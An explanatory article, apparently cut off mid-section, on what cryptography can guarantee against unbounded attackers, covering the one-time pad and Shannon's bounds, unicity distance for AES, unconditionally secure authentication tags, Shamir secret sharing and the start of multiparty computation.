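# Unconditional security and unproven hardness: what cryptography can guarantee against any attacker

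## What does it mean for a cryptosystem to be secure, and against whom?

Cryptography, which keeps information private and verifies where it came from, offers two very different kinds of guarantee. A few ciphers protect a message against any amount of computation, because what the attacker sees doesn't contain the information needed to recover it. The best known is the one-time pad, which combines the message with a random secret key that is as long as the message and used only once. Nearly all other encryption, including the kind used for ordinary web browsing, sends data that does determine the message, and relies on the message taking far too long to compute. Nobody has proved that it takes that long. So whether an attacker with enormous intelligence or hardware could read a given message depends first on which guarantee protects it.

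### Keys, ciphers and signatures

A sender wants to get a readable message, the *plaintext*, to a receiver over a channel on which somebody else is listening. The sender feeds the plaintext and a *key*, usually a string of random bits, into an encryption algorithm and sends the resulting *ciphertext* over the channel. The receiver recovers the plaintext by running a matching decryption algorithm with a key. The eavesdropper has the ciphertext but not the decryption key. A *cryptosystem* consists of the algorithms and the rule for choosing keys.

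In *secret-key* encryption, such as AES, the standard cipher for bulk data, both parties hold the same key. They have to agree on it beforehand by courier or some other private route. Diffie and Hellman (1976) pointed out in *New Directions in Cryptography* that this scales badly, because *n* users form (n² − n)/2 pairs, so 1,000 people who all want to talk privately with each other need 499,500 keys. They proposed *public-key* encryption, in which each user makes a pair of keys, publishes the encrypting key and keeps the decrypting key private. Anyone can then send the user a message that only the user can read. For this to work, computing the private key from the public key has to be infeasible, which is already a claim about how hard a computation is.

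Security includes authenticity as well as privacy. An attacker who can write to the channel may forge a message, alter one or replay an old one, and encryption generally does not prevent this. If the two parties share a key, the sender can attach an *authentication tag*, a short string computed from the message and the key, which the receiver recomputes and compares. A tag keeps outsiders from forging messages, but it can't settle a dispute between the two parties, because either of them could have made it. Diffie and Hellman gave the example of a stockbroker who forges orders from clients, or a client who disowns a real order once it loses money. Settling such disputes requires a *digital signature*, which the signer produces with a private key and anybody can check with the public one.

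Only the key to a cryptosystem should have to stay secret. In 1883, August Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers, one of which was that the enemy could steal the system without causing trouble. *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern version, which is that security must lie in the choice of keys alone and designers should treat everything else, including the algorithm, as public knowledge. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, put it as "the enemy knows the system". Users can replace a leaked key quickly, but replacing a leaked design means replacing all the equipment. A commercial standard also has to be public if strangers are to use it.

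### What counts as a break

"Secure" is harder to define than it sounds. In *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*, Katz and Lindell report the definitions their students propose. A common first attempt is that no attacker can find the key, but a "cipher" that ignores its key and sends the plaintext unchanged meets that definition. The next is that no attacker can find the plaintext, but a cipher that reveals 90% of an employment contract, possibly including the salary, meets that one. Even a cipher that hides every character could reveal whether the salary is above $100,000. Katz and Lindell settle on the definition that no attacker can compute *any* function of the plaintext from the ciphertext.

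Katz and Lindell's general form for a security definition is that "no adversary of a specified power can achieve a specified break". Power covers the attacker's computing resources and access. Some attackers have only ciphertext. Others also have some of the matching plaintext, for example because a company encrypted a press release and later published it. The strongest attackers Diffie and Hellman describe can get messages of their own choosing encrypted. A firm might do this by sending a proposal to a competitor, who encrypts it and forwards it to headquarters. Diffie and Hellman argued for judging systems against the stronger kinds of access, because users of a system that withstands them need not worry about what text their opponents have managed to plant.

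The definition puts no limit on the attacker's *strategy*. Katz and Lindell insist on this because nobody can foresee what attackers will try, and past attempts to do so have failed badly. A proof of security in this form therefore covers every method an attacker of the stated power could use, including methods nobody has thought of yet.

### The unbounded attacker and the feasible one

Shannon (1949), in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, asked how secure a cipher is against an enemy with unlimited time and manpower. This is the *unbounded attacker*, who can run any computation at all, however long, and lacks only the secret key. Diffie and Hellman call a system *unconditionally secure* if it resists this attacker and *computationally secure* if it would fall to unlimited computation but the computation costs too much. (*Information-theoretic security* is another name for the unconditional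 kind.)

They illustrate the difference with the three-letter ciphertext XMD, produced by a cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another. The plaintext might be "now", "and" or "the", and no amount of time would settle which, because too many sensible answers fit. If the same cipher and key have produced a whole page of text, only one readable page fits. The ciphertext then determines the plaintext, and the message is protected by the work needed to find it.

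The strongest form of unconditional security for a cipher is *perfect secrecy*. Li, in *Notes on Information Theoretic Security*, defines it with one equation, which must hold for every message *m*, every ciphertext *c*, and whatever the attacker believed beforehand:

Pr[message = *m* | ciphertext = *c*] = Pr[message = *m*]

In words, seeing the ciphertext does not change the probability of any message. The equation does not involve time or computing power, so having more of either does not help an attacker. The one-time pad satisfies this condition but needs a key as long as all the messages it encrypts combined, and Shannon proved that every perfectly secret cipher needs a key at least that long.

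Most users won't accept what unconditional security requires. Aumann and Rabin (1999) reach the usual conclusion that practical schemes need some limit on the eavesdropper's power, and most modern cryptography assumes a limit on computation. The mathematician John Nash had reached the same idea in 1955, in letters to the US National Security Agency that stayed classified until 2012 and are quoted in Rosulek's *Basing Cryptography on Intractable Computations*. Nash saw that when a key has a practical length, about as many bits of ciphertext as the key has are enough to more or less determine it, so the cipher is not secure in principle. But he argued that it is still secure in practice if extracting the key takes a long enough computation, and that ciphers should be compared by how fast that computation grows with key length.

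Modern definitions of security use a *security parameter*, written λ, which the designer chooses and which is often equal to the key length in bits. Honest users and feasible attackers run in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of λ, such as λ² or λ³. Trying every λ-bit key takes about 2^λ steps, which grows faster than any fixed power of λ. An attacker could also guess correctly by luck, so the definitions allow some chance of success, but it must be *negligible*, meaning that as λ grows, it shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in λ. This condition ensures that an attacker who repeats the attack a polynomial number of times still has only a negligible chance of success.

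For example, a 20-bit key has about a million possible values, so an attacker who makes a thousand guesses finds it about one time in a thousand. With a key twice as long, at 40 bits, a thousand guesses succeed only about one time in a billion, which is a million times less often.

Polynomial time doesn't give engineers a measure of security for a particular key, though. An algorithm that takes λ^1000 steps counts as feasible, even though it would be far too slow to run in practice. Goldwasser notes in *Mathematical Foundations of Modern Cryptography* that a function can meet the formal definition of being hard to invert and still be easy to invert on 512-bit inputs, because the definition only concerns what happens as inputs grow without end. Practitioners therefore also quote a *security level in bits*. A scheme has *n*-bit security if the best known attack takes about 2^n operations, and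 *n* is often smaller than the key length. In a presentation for NIST, the US standards institute, Regenscheid (2026) rates RSA with 3,072-bit keys and ECDSA, a signature scheme on a 256-bit elliptic curve, at the same 128 bits against ordinary computers. Both have attacks far faster than trying every key, but RSA needs the longer key because its attacks are faster for a given key size.

Newer post-quantum schemes, intended to resist quantum computers too, get a numbered category instead, based on a comparison with a standard such as AES-256. Barker and Barker (2025) added those categories to NIST's draft key-management guidance.

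All these security levels are based on the best attacks cryptanalysts have found so far. They aren't proven minimums for the work needed to break a system, and one good new algorithm can lower them.

### Two senses of "provably secure"

Cryptographers use the phrase "provably secure" in two senses. The one-time pad is unconditionally secure, because the equation above can be proved from the definition of the cipher and a random key. For many public-key schemes, the proof shows only that the scheme is secure if some problem, such as factoring large numbers, is hard. Katz and Lindell conclude that a conditional proof guarantees security unless the assumption is false or the definition of security leaves out something about the real world.

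Conditional proofs rely on *reductions*. To show that breaking a scheme is at least as hard as factoring, a designer assumes that some program breaks the scheme and writes a second program that uses it to factor. The second program takes a number to factor, disguises it as a public key for the scheme, passes it to the first program, and converts the output into the factors. If this conversion work is feasible, any feasible break of the scheme also gives a feasible way to factor. So if factoring is infeasible, breaking the scheme is too. The proof covers all attack strategies at once because it doesn't depend on how the first program works. Goldwasser calls such reductions a double-edged sword: either the cryptosystem is superb, or someone breaks it and mathematicians get the fast factoring algorithm they have always wanted.

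A security proof by reduction still depends on an unproven assumption. The definition of security accounts for the attacker's ingenuity, but a clever enough person might prove the assumption false, for example by finding a fast factoring method. The reduction helps by giving the designer something better to scrutinize. Katz and Lindell observe that one could always "prove" a scheme secure by assuming that it is. Cryptographers reject this because a simple problem that many people have tried to solve for years deserves more trust than an assumption tailored to one construction.

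A security proof, whether unconditional or based on an unproven hardness assumption, covers only the attacks its definition of security allows. Katz and Lindell describe encryption schemes with correct proofs that engineers put on smart cards. Attackers worked out the key by measuring the card's power consumption while it ran. The proofs didn't rule this out because their definition gave the attacker ciphertexts but not power measurements.

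### P, NP and why hard in the worst case is not enough

The hardness assumptions are difficult to prove because proving them would also settle the best-known open question in computer science, whether P equals NP. *P* is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. *NP* is the class for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. In the knapsack problem, for example, you are given a list of numbers and a total, and must find some of the numbers that add up to the total. Checking an answer takes only addition, but finding one may mean searching through 2^100 combinations if the list has 100 numbers, and nobody knows a method that is fast on every list. Everything in P is also in NP. Most researchers believe that NP is larger, so that some problems are easier to check than to solve, but nobody has proved it.

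Breaking an ordinary cipher is an NP problem, as Diffie and Hellman showed. An attacker can guess a key, encrypt a known piece of plaintext with it, and compare the result with the ciphertext. Encryption has to be fast for the honest users, so this check is fast too. If P equalled NP, a polynomial-time method would find the key. So a proof that any such cipher is secure would also prove that P and NP differ. Mathematicians know of problems outside P, but none whose solutions a program can check quickly, and a cipher needs a problem of that kind. The argument doesn't apply to the one-time pad, because every candidate key turns the ciphertext into some message and the attacker can't tell which one is real.

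Goldwasser notes that P ≠ NP is necessary for many of the goals of modern cryptography but not known to be sufficient. P ≠ NP is a statement about *worst-case* hardness, which means that no fast method solves every instance of a problem. But users of a cipher pick their keys at random, so they need *average-case* hardness, which means that a randomly drawn instance is hard except with negligible probability.

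The gap between worst-case and average difficulty can be huge. Knapsack is among the hardest problems in NP in the worst case, but if the list is 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, writing the total in binary solves it (13 is 8 + 4 + 1). Diffie and Hellman give a less obvious example. The sum of 100 numbers of 32 bits each is at most 39 bits long, so many combinations share any given total, and an attacker needs about 2^38 tries on average to find one of them, not 2^100. Diffie and Hellman also warned that the proofs linking the hardest NP problems, which show that a fast method for one gives a fast method for all, stop working when difficulty is measured on average instead of in the worst case.

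### What even an outright proof assumes

Maurer wrote in *Information-Theoretic Cryptography* (1999) that "the computational security of every practical cryptographic system relies on an unproven intractability assumption". That is still true in 2026.

In Maurer's account, unconditional schemes need no intractability assumption, but they do rely on an assumption about "the probabilistic behavior of the universe", for instance about the noise in a channel or the outcome of a quantum measurement. Computational schemes need a similar assumption. At the very least, their users assume that they can generate random keys and that those keys are independent of everything the attacker knew beforehand. The security of the one-time pad depends mainly on this assumption. If an attacker can predict the generator that produces the "random" bits, Shannon's theorem is still true but doesn't apply to the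 messages encrypted with them.

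## Why can no amount of computation break a one-time pad?

The one-time pad needs only one operation, *exclusive or* (XOR, written ⊕). The XOR of two bits is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ. The sender takes a message of *n* bits and a secret key of *n* random bits, each chosen by a fair coin flip, and XORs them bit by bit to get the ciphertext. The receiver XORs the ciphertext with the same key, which undoes the first XOR and recovers the message. Both parties then destroy the key.

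Frank Miller published a version of the one-time pad for commercial telegrams in 1882, and Gilbert Vernam, an AT&T engineer, devised one for teleprinters in 1917. The theory came later, in Shannon's 1949 paper, which grew out of a classified report he wrote in 1945 (Diffie, 2015).

### Eight messages and eight keys

Suppose a headquarters sends one of eight three-bit orders. Today's order is 010 and the key is 111, so the ciphertext is 010 ⊕ 111 = 101. An eavesdropper sees 101 and knows how the cipher works and how often the headquarters sends each order. The eavesdropper tries all eight keys.

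| Order | Only key that turns it into 101 | Probability before seeing 101 | Probability of this order and this key together | Probability after seeing 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 101 | 40% | 5% | 40% |
| 001 | 100 | 20% | 2.5% | 20% |
| 010 | 111 | 10% | 1.25% | 10% |
| 011 | 110 | 10% | 1.25% | 10% |
| 100 | 001 | 5% | 0.625% | 5% |
| 101 | 000 | 5% | 0.625% | 5% |
| 110 | 011 | 5% | 0.625% | 5% |
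| 111 | 010 | 5% | 0.625% | 5% |

The fourth column is the third multiplied by 1/8, because the sender picks each key one time in eight. Its entries add up to 12.5%, which is the overall chance of seeing 101. Dividing each entry by 12.5% gives the last column, which matches the third. The search has produced every possible order once, and nothing shows that 010 is the real one. The eavesdropper still thinks 000 is the most likely order, even though today's order is 010.

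Banning the key 000 would weaken the cipher, even though that key leaves the order unencrypted. Without it, no key turns the order 101 into the ciphertext 101, so anyone who saw 101 could rule out that order.

For comparison, Smart's *Cryptography* works through a cipher with four messages and only three keys. Before the attacker sees any ciphertext, there is a 30% chance that the message sent is *d*. One of the ciphertexts raises that to about 86% and rules out two of the other messages. The attacker can work this out with little computing power, using the encryption table and Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence.

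### The proof for messages of any length

Perfect secrecy means that seeing the ciphertext does not change the probability of any message. Shannon showed in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* that a cipher has this property exactly when any given ciphertext is equally likely whichever message the sender chose.

The pad meets the simpler condition. Take any *n*-bit message *m* and any *n*-bit ciphertext *c*. Exactly one key connects them, namely *m* ⊕ *c*, and the sender picks that key with probability 1/2^n. So Pr[ciphertext = *c* | message = *m*] is 1/2^n for every *m*. Bayes' theorem then gives

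Pr[message = *m* | ciphertext = *c*] = (Pr[message = *m*] × 1/2^n) / (sum over all messages *m′* of Pr[message = *m′*] × 1/2^n)

The factor 1/2^n cancels, leaving the sum of the prior probabilities of all messages in the denominator. That sum is 1, so the right-hand side equals Pr[message = *m*]. The proof assumes only that all keys are equally likely and that the key is chosen independently of the message.

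Instead of trying keys, an attacker could search the ciphertext for patterns, run it through a quantum computer, or apply a method that nobody has invented yet. Call the procedure *f* and suppose it outputs *y*. If the message is *m*, the chance of getting *y* is the number of ciphertexts on which *f* outputs *y*, divided by 2^n. (If *f* makes random choices, average over them.) This chance doesn't depend on *m*, so *y* is equally likely under every message and, by Bayes' theorem again, seeing it doesn't change the probability of any message. The same is true for every *f*, so a more intelligent attacker can't learn more by choosing a different one.

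The one-time pad is a counterexample to the popular view that "human ingenuity cannot concoct a cipher which human ingenuity cannot resolve". Reyzin's *Notes for BU CAS CS 538* quotes this line from Edgar Allan Poe, an amateur cryptographer whose generalization was reasonable given the ciphers he had seen.

For example, Smart encrypts HELLO by shifting each letter forward by the matching letter of the random key FUIAT (A shifts by 0, B by 1 and so on), which gives MYTLH. But the key BYAHQ decrypts MYTLH to LATER, and some other key decrypts it to any other five letters you choose. So if someone finds a key that turns the ciphertext into a plausible message, the ciphertext gives no evidence that this message was the one sent.

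An attacker can still guess the message from other information. If they have good reason to believe it is HELLO, the ciphertext won't weaken that belief. An attacker who knows the first half of a message can XOR it with the matching ciphertext to get the first half of the key. But the key bits are independent, so this doesn't help them find the rest of the key.

### Why the key has to be so long

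Shortening the key would weaken the secrecy. Suppose the headquarters saves a bit by making the third key bit a copy of the second. Only four keys are then possible: 000, 011, 100 and 111. An eavesdropper who sees 101 decrypts it under all four and gets 101, 110, 001 and 010. This rules out the order 000, which had a 40% chance, and raises the probability of the real order, 010, from 10% to 25%.

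Any cipher with too few keys has this defect, however it is designed. To prove this, Reyzin takes any ciphertext that can occur and decrypts it under every key. Each key gives at most one message, so if there are fewer keys than messages, at least one message never comes up. The sender can't have sent that message, because the right key would have produced it. Seeing the ciphertext therefore reduces that message's probability to zero, so the cipher is not perfectly secret. A perfectly secret cipher for *n*-bit messages needs at least 2^n keys, which means at least *n* bits of key.

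Having enough keys is necessary for perfect secrecy but not sufficient. Li gives a cipher with three messages, three keys and four ciphertexts in which one ciphertext can come from messages *a* and *c* but not *b*. Smart states that when the numbers of messages, ciphertexts and keys are all equal, a cipher is perfectly secret if and only if every key is equally likely and, for each message and ciphertext, exactly one key encrypts that message to that ciphertext.

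Shannon also put the bound in terms of *entropy*, his measure of uncertainty in bits. If the possible outcomes have probabilities *p*, the entropy *H* is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over all of them. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and the eight orders in the table have about 2.5 bits, less than 3 because some are much likelier than others. Perfect secrecy requires

H(K) ≥ H(M)

where K is the key and M the message. To see why, imagine an attacker who has the ciphertext. If someone handed over the key, the attacker could decrypt, so the attacker's uncertainty about the message can't exceed the uncertainty about the key. With perfect secrecy the uncertainty about the message is still the full H(M), and so H(K) must be at least that much.

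The entropy form of the bound allows the key to be shorter than the message. Shannon noted that a sender can compress the message before applying the pad, so the key only has to cover the information in the message. English carries far less information than its letters could hold, so compression cuts the key to a third or less. No method can shorten the key further on average. (The compressed length varies from message to message, and the eavesdropper can see it.) *Optimal Randomizer Efficiency in the Bounded-Storage Model* notes that the bound still holds if the two parties first talk back and forth over a public channel that the eavesdropper can hear.

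### Tolerating a small error saves almost nothing

Perfect secrecy is a strict demand, and one might hope that a tiny, harmless leak would allow a much shorter key. Dodis (2012), in *Shannon Impossibility, Revisited*, worked out how much shorter. He allows decryption to fail with some probability γ. He also allows the attacker an advantage of ε, which measures how much better than chance an attacker can tell a message's real ciphertext from an unrelated one. Against an unbounded attacker, when all messages are equally likely, the scheme still needs

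number of keys ≥ number of messages × (1 − ε − γ)

If ε and γ are both 1%, the cipher needs at least 98% as many keys as messages, so the key can be only about 0.03 bits shorter than the message. A 1,000-bit message still needs a key of at least 999.97 bits. Even allowing an advantage of 50%, which no user would accept, shortens the key by only one bit.

The attacker in Dodis's proof receives a message and a ciphertext, decrypts the ciphertext under every key, and answers "yes" if any result matches the message. If the ciphertext encrypts the message, the attacker answers "yes" with probability at least 1 − γ. If the ciphertext is unrelated to the message, each key has at most a one in |M| chance of decrypting it to that message, where |M| is the number of messages, so the probability of a "yes" is at most the number of keys divided by |M|. These two probabilities can differ by at most ε,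 and rearranging that inequality gives the bound.

Limiting the attacker's computing power doesn't help by itself either. Suppose feasible attackers must have an advantage of exactly zero. For any message and ciphertext, there is a simple program that outputs "yes" for that pair and "no" for everything else, and it runs in the time it takes to read them. If every such program has zero advantage, all the probabilities match exactly, so the cipher is perfectly secret and Shannon's bound applies again, apart from the allowance for decryption failures. Dodis concludes that a cipher with a substantially shorter key can be secure only if the attacker is limited and is also allowed a non-zero chance of success. This is why definitions of computational security include both conditions.

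### How much text gives away an AES key

An unbounded attacker can break a cipher with a short key after surprisingly little text, because language is redundant. If all strings of letters were equally likely, each letter would carry log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits. English letters carry far less, because most strings are gibberish. The textbook *Cryptography: Theory and Practice* gives an experimental range of 1.0 to 1.5 bits per letter. At the upper figure, each letter has about 3.2 bits of redundancy.

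An unbounded attacker can decrypt a message of *N* letters under all 2^128 possible keys of AES-128, which has 128-bit keys. Wrong keys should give roughly random letters. Only about one random string in 2^(3.2*N) looks like English, so the expected number of wrong keys that give sensible text is about 2^(128 − 3.2*N). This number is enormous for a short message but falls to about 1 when *N* is 128/3.2, or 40 letters. At 50 letters it is 2^−32, so the chance that any wrong key gives sensible text is about one in four billion.

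Shannon called this length the *unicity distance* and estimated it as the entropy of the key divided by the redundancy per letter. Each letter of ciphertext removes about 3.2 bits of the attacker's uncertainty about the key, and after 40 letters no uncertainty is left. The one-time pad never reaches this point because each new letter adds 4.7 new bits of key, more than the redundancy can remove.

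Forty letters is about half a line of print, and everything the sender encrypts with the same key counts toward that total. An unbounded attacker could therefore identify practically every AES key in use. The attacker needs even less ciphertext if they already know some of the plaintext. AES encrypts 128-bit blocks, and two blocks with known plaintext would normally be enough to rule out every key except the right one.

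The figure of 40 assumes that the sender packs letters tightly, at 4.7 bits each. Computers usually store a letter in 8 bits, which adds redundancy. Markowitz (2003), in *AES-128 keys unique for fixed plaintext/ciphertext pair?*, cites a figure of about 150 bits of ciphertext, or 19 characters, for such text under a 128-bit key. The figure of 40 also depends on the entropy of English, which is uncertain. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) used language models to estimate how predictable text is and got a result consistent with 1 bit per character, which would shorten the distance to about 35 letters. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) estimated 0.77 bits for English prose from Project Gutenberg, counting the space as a 27th letter, which gives about 32. The conclusion is the same with any of these figures.

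The assumption that wrong keys give random text is harder to check for AES, but it worked well for the ciphers of Shannon's day. For a cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, he calculated a unicity distance of about 27 letters. He reported that in practice 30 letters nearly always have a single solution, while with 20 it is usually easy to find several. Very short texts can be ambiguous even when the key is tiny. *Cryptography: Theory and Practice* gives a five-letter example for the cipher that shifts every letter by the same amount. The ciphertext WNAJW decrypts to "river" under a shift of 5 and to "arena" under a shift of 22, and an attacker cannot tell which is right.

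Shannon also considered having the sender compress the message to remove the redundancy that reveals the key. With perfect compression, every key would decrypt to a plausible message, and the attacker could never settle on one, however much ciphertext they had. But this is weaker than perfect secrecy, since the attacker would still have narrowed the message down to one candidate per key. The compression also has to match the language very closely. Shannon warned that a change in the kind of text, or a word the attacker expects to find, would make the system vulnerable again.

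### What the pad doesn't hide or prevent

The proof defines perfect secrecy for messages of one fixed length. The ciphertext is as long as the message, so if an army answers in ordinary text, an eavesdropper can tell "no" from "yes" by length alone. In Shannon's version of this case, each answer is a single bit, encrypted with one bit of key. More generally, users can pad short messages until all messages are the same length. The eavesdropper also learns that a message was sent. Shannon's remedy was to treat "no message" as one of the possible messages, and to encrypt and send it too. Padding and sending "no message" both use more key.

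The pad also does not stop an attacker from changing a message. O'Neill's *Perfect Security and One-Time Pad* lists this weakness by its usual name, *malleability*. If an attacker flips a bit of the ciphertext in transit, the same bit flips in the decrypted message, because (*m* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ *d* = (*m* ⊕ *d*) ⊕ *k* for any pattern of flips *d*.

Say a bank sends the instruction PAY $100 in standard ASCII, where the character 1 is 00110001 and the character 9 is 00111001. These differ in one bit. An attacker who knows the form of the instruction can flip that bit in the ciphertext, and the receiver decrypts PAY $900. The attacker needs neither the key nor any computing power. Perfect secrecy still holds, since the attacker has learned nothing from the ciphertext, but the bank has lost $800. To detect the change, the bank needs an authentication tag, and there are tags that even an attacker with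 unlimited computing power can't reliably forge.

The proof also assumes that the key is used only once. If two messages are encrypted with the same key, XORing the ciphertexts cancels the key and leaves the XOR of the two messages. American codebreakers exploited key reuse in the Venona project.

### What it costs to supply the key

How practical the pad's key length is depends on how much the users send each other, though O'Neill calls it "completely impractical". An embassy that exchanges 1,000 messages a day with its capital, each of 2,000 characters at 8 bits, uses 2 megabytes of key a day, or 730 megabytes a year. A courier could deliver enough key for decades on one memory stick. Shannon recommended perfect systems for this sort of traffic, such as correspondence between the highest levels of command, and Smart notes that military and diplomatic services have used them.

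An ordinary data link would use up a one-time pad quickly. If two company offices each send the other an average of 100 megabits per second around the clock, each direction carries 8.64 trillion bits a day, or 1.08 terabytes. The two directions together need 2.16 terabytes of fresh key every day, whereas an AES-256 key for the same link takes up 32 bytes. Identical 20-terabyte drives of one-time pad key, one at each office, would last nine days. Over a year the company would have to generate nearly 800 terabytes of truly random bits, copy them, carry them to both offices without anyone reading them on the way, guard them until use, and destroy them afterwards.

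The offices can't send the pad over the link itself, because they would have to encrypt it. Smart points out that this requires another key, which must be just as long for perfect secrecy. A pad is useful when the parties can meet before they know what they will need to say, since the courier can travel at a safe time and months later the parties can send a message instantly. It can't help a shopper buying from a website for the first time.

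Large groups need much more key because each pair of members needs its own pad. A group of 1,000 people has 499,500 pairs. If each pad holds 10 gigabytes, each person has to store almost 10 terabytes of key, and the group needs about 5,000 terabytes in total. Yet a video call at 3 megabits per second each way uses 2.7 gigabytes of key an hour, so any two members would run out after less than four hours of talking.

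Many practical ciphers use a program to expand a short shared random key into a pad of any length. These ciphers may be very hard to break, but only the random bits in the original key count toward Shannon's bound. A 128-bit key can produce at most 2^128 different pads, however long they are, so an attacker with unlimited computing power and the ciphertext of a few lines of English can try them all and keep the one that gives readable text.

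## What else can be protected against an attacker with unlimited computing power?

An authentication tag would have stopped the $800 theft in the last section. Even an attacker with unlimited computing power can forge certain kinds of tag only by luck, and these tags need far less key than the one-time pad does.

### A tag that only a lucky guess can forge

Carter and Wegman (1981), in *New hash functions and their use in authentication and set equality*, worked out how to build such tags. The simplest uses a prime number *p* and arithmetic *modulo p*, which keeps only the remainder after division by *p*. The message is a number *m* from 0 to *p* − 1, the secret key is a pair of random numbers *a* and *b* from the same range, and the tag is

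t = a·m + b mod p

If *p* = 7 and the key is *a* = 3, *b* = 5, message 2 gets the tag 4, the remainder when 3·2 + 5 = 11 is divided by 7. A forger intercepts message 2 with its tag and wants the receiver to accept message 5 instead. The forger can try all 49 keys, but seven of them give message 2 the tag 4, one for each value of *a*.

| Possible *a* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
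| The *b* that gives message 2 the tag 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| Tag for message 5 under that key | 4 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

Every possible tag appears once in the bottom row. The correct tag is 6, but the forger has no reason to prefer it, so the forgery succeeds one time in seven.

The same thing happens with any prime *p*. Subtracting the equation for the real message *m* from the one for the forged message *m′* shows that the forger needs the tag *t* + *a*·(*m′* − *m*). After the forger sees one message and its tag, all *p* values of *a* are still equally likely. Multiplying them by the nonzero number *m′* − *m* gives *p* different results modulo *p*, so each tag has probability exactly 1/*p* of being right. With a prime near 2^128, the forger has about one chance in 2^128 per attempt, and more computing power doesn't help. The forger also can't test guesses in private, because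 only the receiver can tell whether a tag is right, and a receiver who gets a run of bad tags can stop accepting messages.

The key is secure for only one message. If the forger also sees message 5 with its real tag, he has two equations in two unknowns and can solve them to get *a* = 3 and *b* = 5. To authenticate more messages, the users can keep *a* and replace only *b* each time, which amounts to encrypting *a*·*m* with a one-time pad.

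So far this is no bargain, since the key is twice as long as the message. The saving comes with long messages. Cut the message into blocks *m*₁ to *m*ₖ and compute

t = b + m₁·a + m₂·a² + … + mₖ·aᵏ mod p

To replace one message with another of the same length, the forger has to guess the difference between their tags. A guess is right only if *a* solves a polynomial equation of degree at most *k*, which has at most *k* solutions, so the forger's chance of success is at most *k*/*p*. A one-gigabyte file has 62.5 million blocks of 128 bits, so with a prime just above 2^128 the chance is at most about 2^−102. The key is still two numbers, about 256 bits, while a one-time pad for the same file would need 8 billion bits.

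Ostrev shows in *An introduction to the theory of unconditionally secure message authentication* that a key of about 2*r* + log₂ *n* bits is enough to keep a forger's chance of success below 2^−*r* for a message of *n* bits, and that no scheme can do this with fewer than 2*r* bits. For the one-gigabyte file and a chance of 2^−100, Ostrev's exact formula gives 237 bits, against a minimum of 200. Maurer explains that the factor of two arises because half the key protects against messages the forger invents and the other half against messages the forger alters.

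An authentication tag only has to be hard to guess, so it doesn't need a key for every possible message, as a perfectly secret cipher does. A forger's guess will sometimes work, but each two bits added to the key halve the chance of that.

### Splitting a secret among several people

Drawn as a graph, the tag is a straight line with a secret slope, and someone who knows the line's height at one point learns nothing about its height at another. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) uses this property to solve a storage problem. A company can lose its only copy of an encryption key, but every extra copy gives thieves another place to look. Encrypting the key doesn't solve the problem, because the company must then store the second key safely.

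Suppose the secret is 4 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. Working modulo 11, the owner picks a random slope, here 5, and draws the line 4 + 5*x*. Its heights at *x* = 1, 2 and 3 are 9, 3 and 8 (after taking remainders), and each person gets one of them as a *share*. Any two people can recover the line from their shares. For example, the first two subtract theirs to get the slope, 3 − 9 = −6, which is 5 modulo 11. They then subtract the slope from the height at *x* = 1 to get the height at *x* = 0, which is the secret, 9 − 5 = 4.

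Without the other shares, the second person knows only that the line has height 3 at *x* = 2. If the secret were 0, a slope of 7 would fit, and if it were 10, a slope of 2 would fit. Each of the eleven possible secrets fits with exactly one slope, and the owner chose the slope at random, so all eleven are as likely as they were before. As with the pad, an attacker can list every possibility and still learn nothing more about the secret.

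To require *k* people instead of two, the owner replaces the line with a random polynomial of degree *k* − 1 whose value at 0 is the secret. Any *k* points determine the polynomial. With only *k* − 1 points, each candidate secret again fits exactly one polynomial. Shamir recommends issuing 2*k* − 1 shares. With five shares and *k* = 3, the company can still recover the secret after a fire destroys two shares, and a thief who copies two of the remaining three learns nothing about it.

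Each share is as long as the secret and can't be shorter. To thieves who hold *k* − 1 shares, the missing one is in effect a key, so it needs as many possible values as the secret has. The scheme is still much less cumbersome than the mechanical version. Shamir quotes a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. It takes 462 padlocks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys.

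The owner can also reissue the shares from time to time, using a new polynomial with the same secret. Shares stolen before the change can't be combined with shares stolen after it, so a burglar who breaks into only one office between changes never collects enough to recover the secret.

### Computing with numbers that nobody may see

People who hold shares can also calculate with the shared numbers without reconstructing them. *Multiparty Computation, an Introduction* (Cramer, Damgård and Nielsen, 2009) gives as examples an election that publishes only the totals and a sealed-bid auction that reveals only the winner and the price.

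Suppose Alice's secret number is 4, Bob's is 2, and Carol helps them. Alice shares out her 4 using the line above, and Bob shares out his 2 using the line 2 + *x*. All three then do arithmetic on their own shares, modulo 11.

| | Alice (*x* = 1) | Bob (*x* = 2) | Carol (*x* = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of 4 | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| Share of 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| The two shares added | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| The two shares multiplied | 5 | 1 | 7 |
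| New share of the product | 0 | 3 | 6 |

Addition takes no communication. Adding two lines gives another line, so the numbers 1, 7 and 2 lie on a line (6 + 6*x*) whose height at 0 is 4 + 2 = 6. If the group wants just the sum, the members reveal only these three numbers.

Multiplication is harder. The numbers 5, 1 and 7 encode the product, but multiplying two lines gives a parabola, so recovering the answer takes all three people instead of two. Another multiplication would raise the degree again, and three people would be too few to determine the curve. The parabola also isn't random, because it has to factor into two lines, and that could leak something about the inputs.

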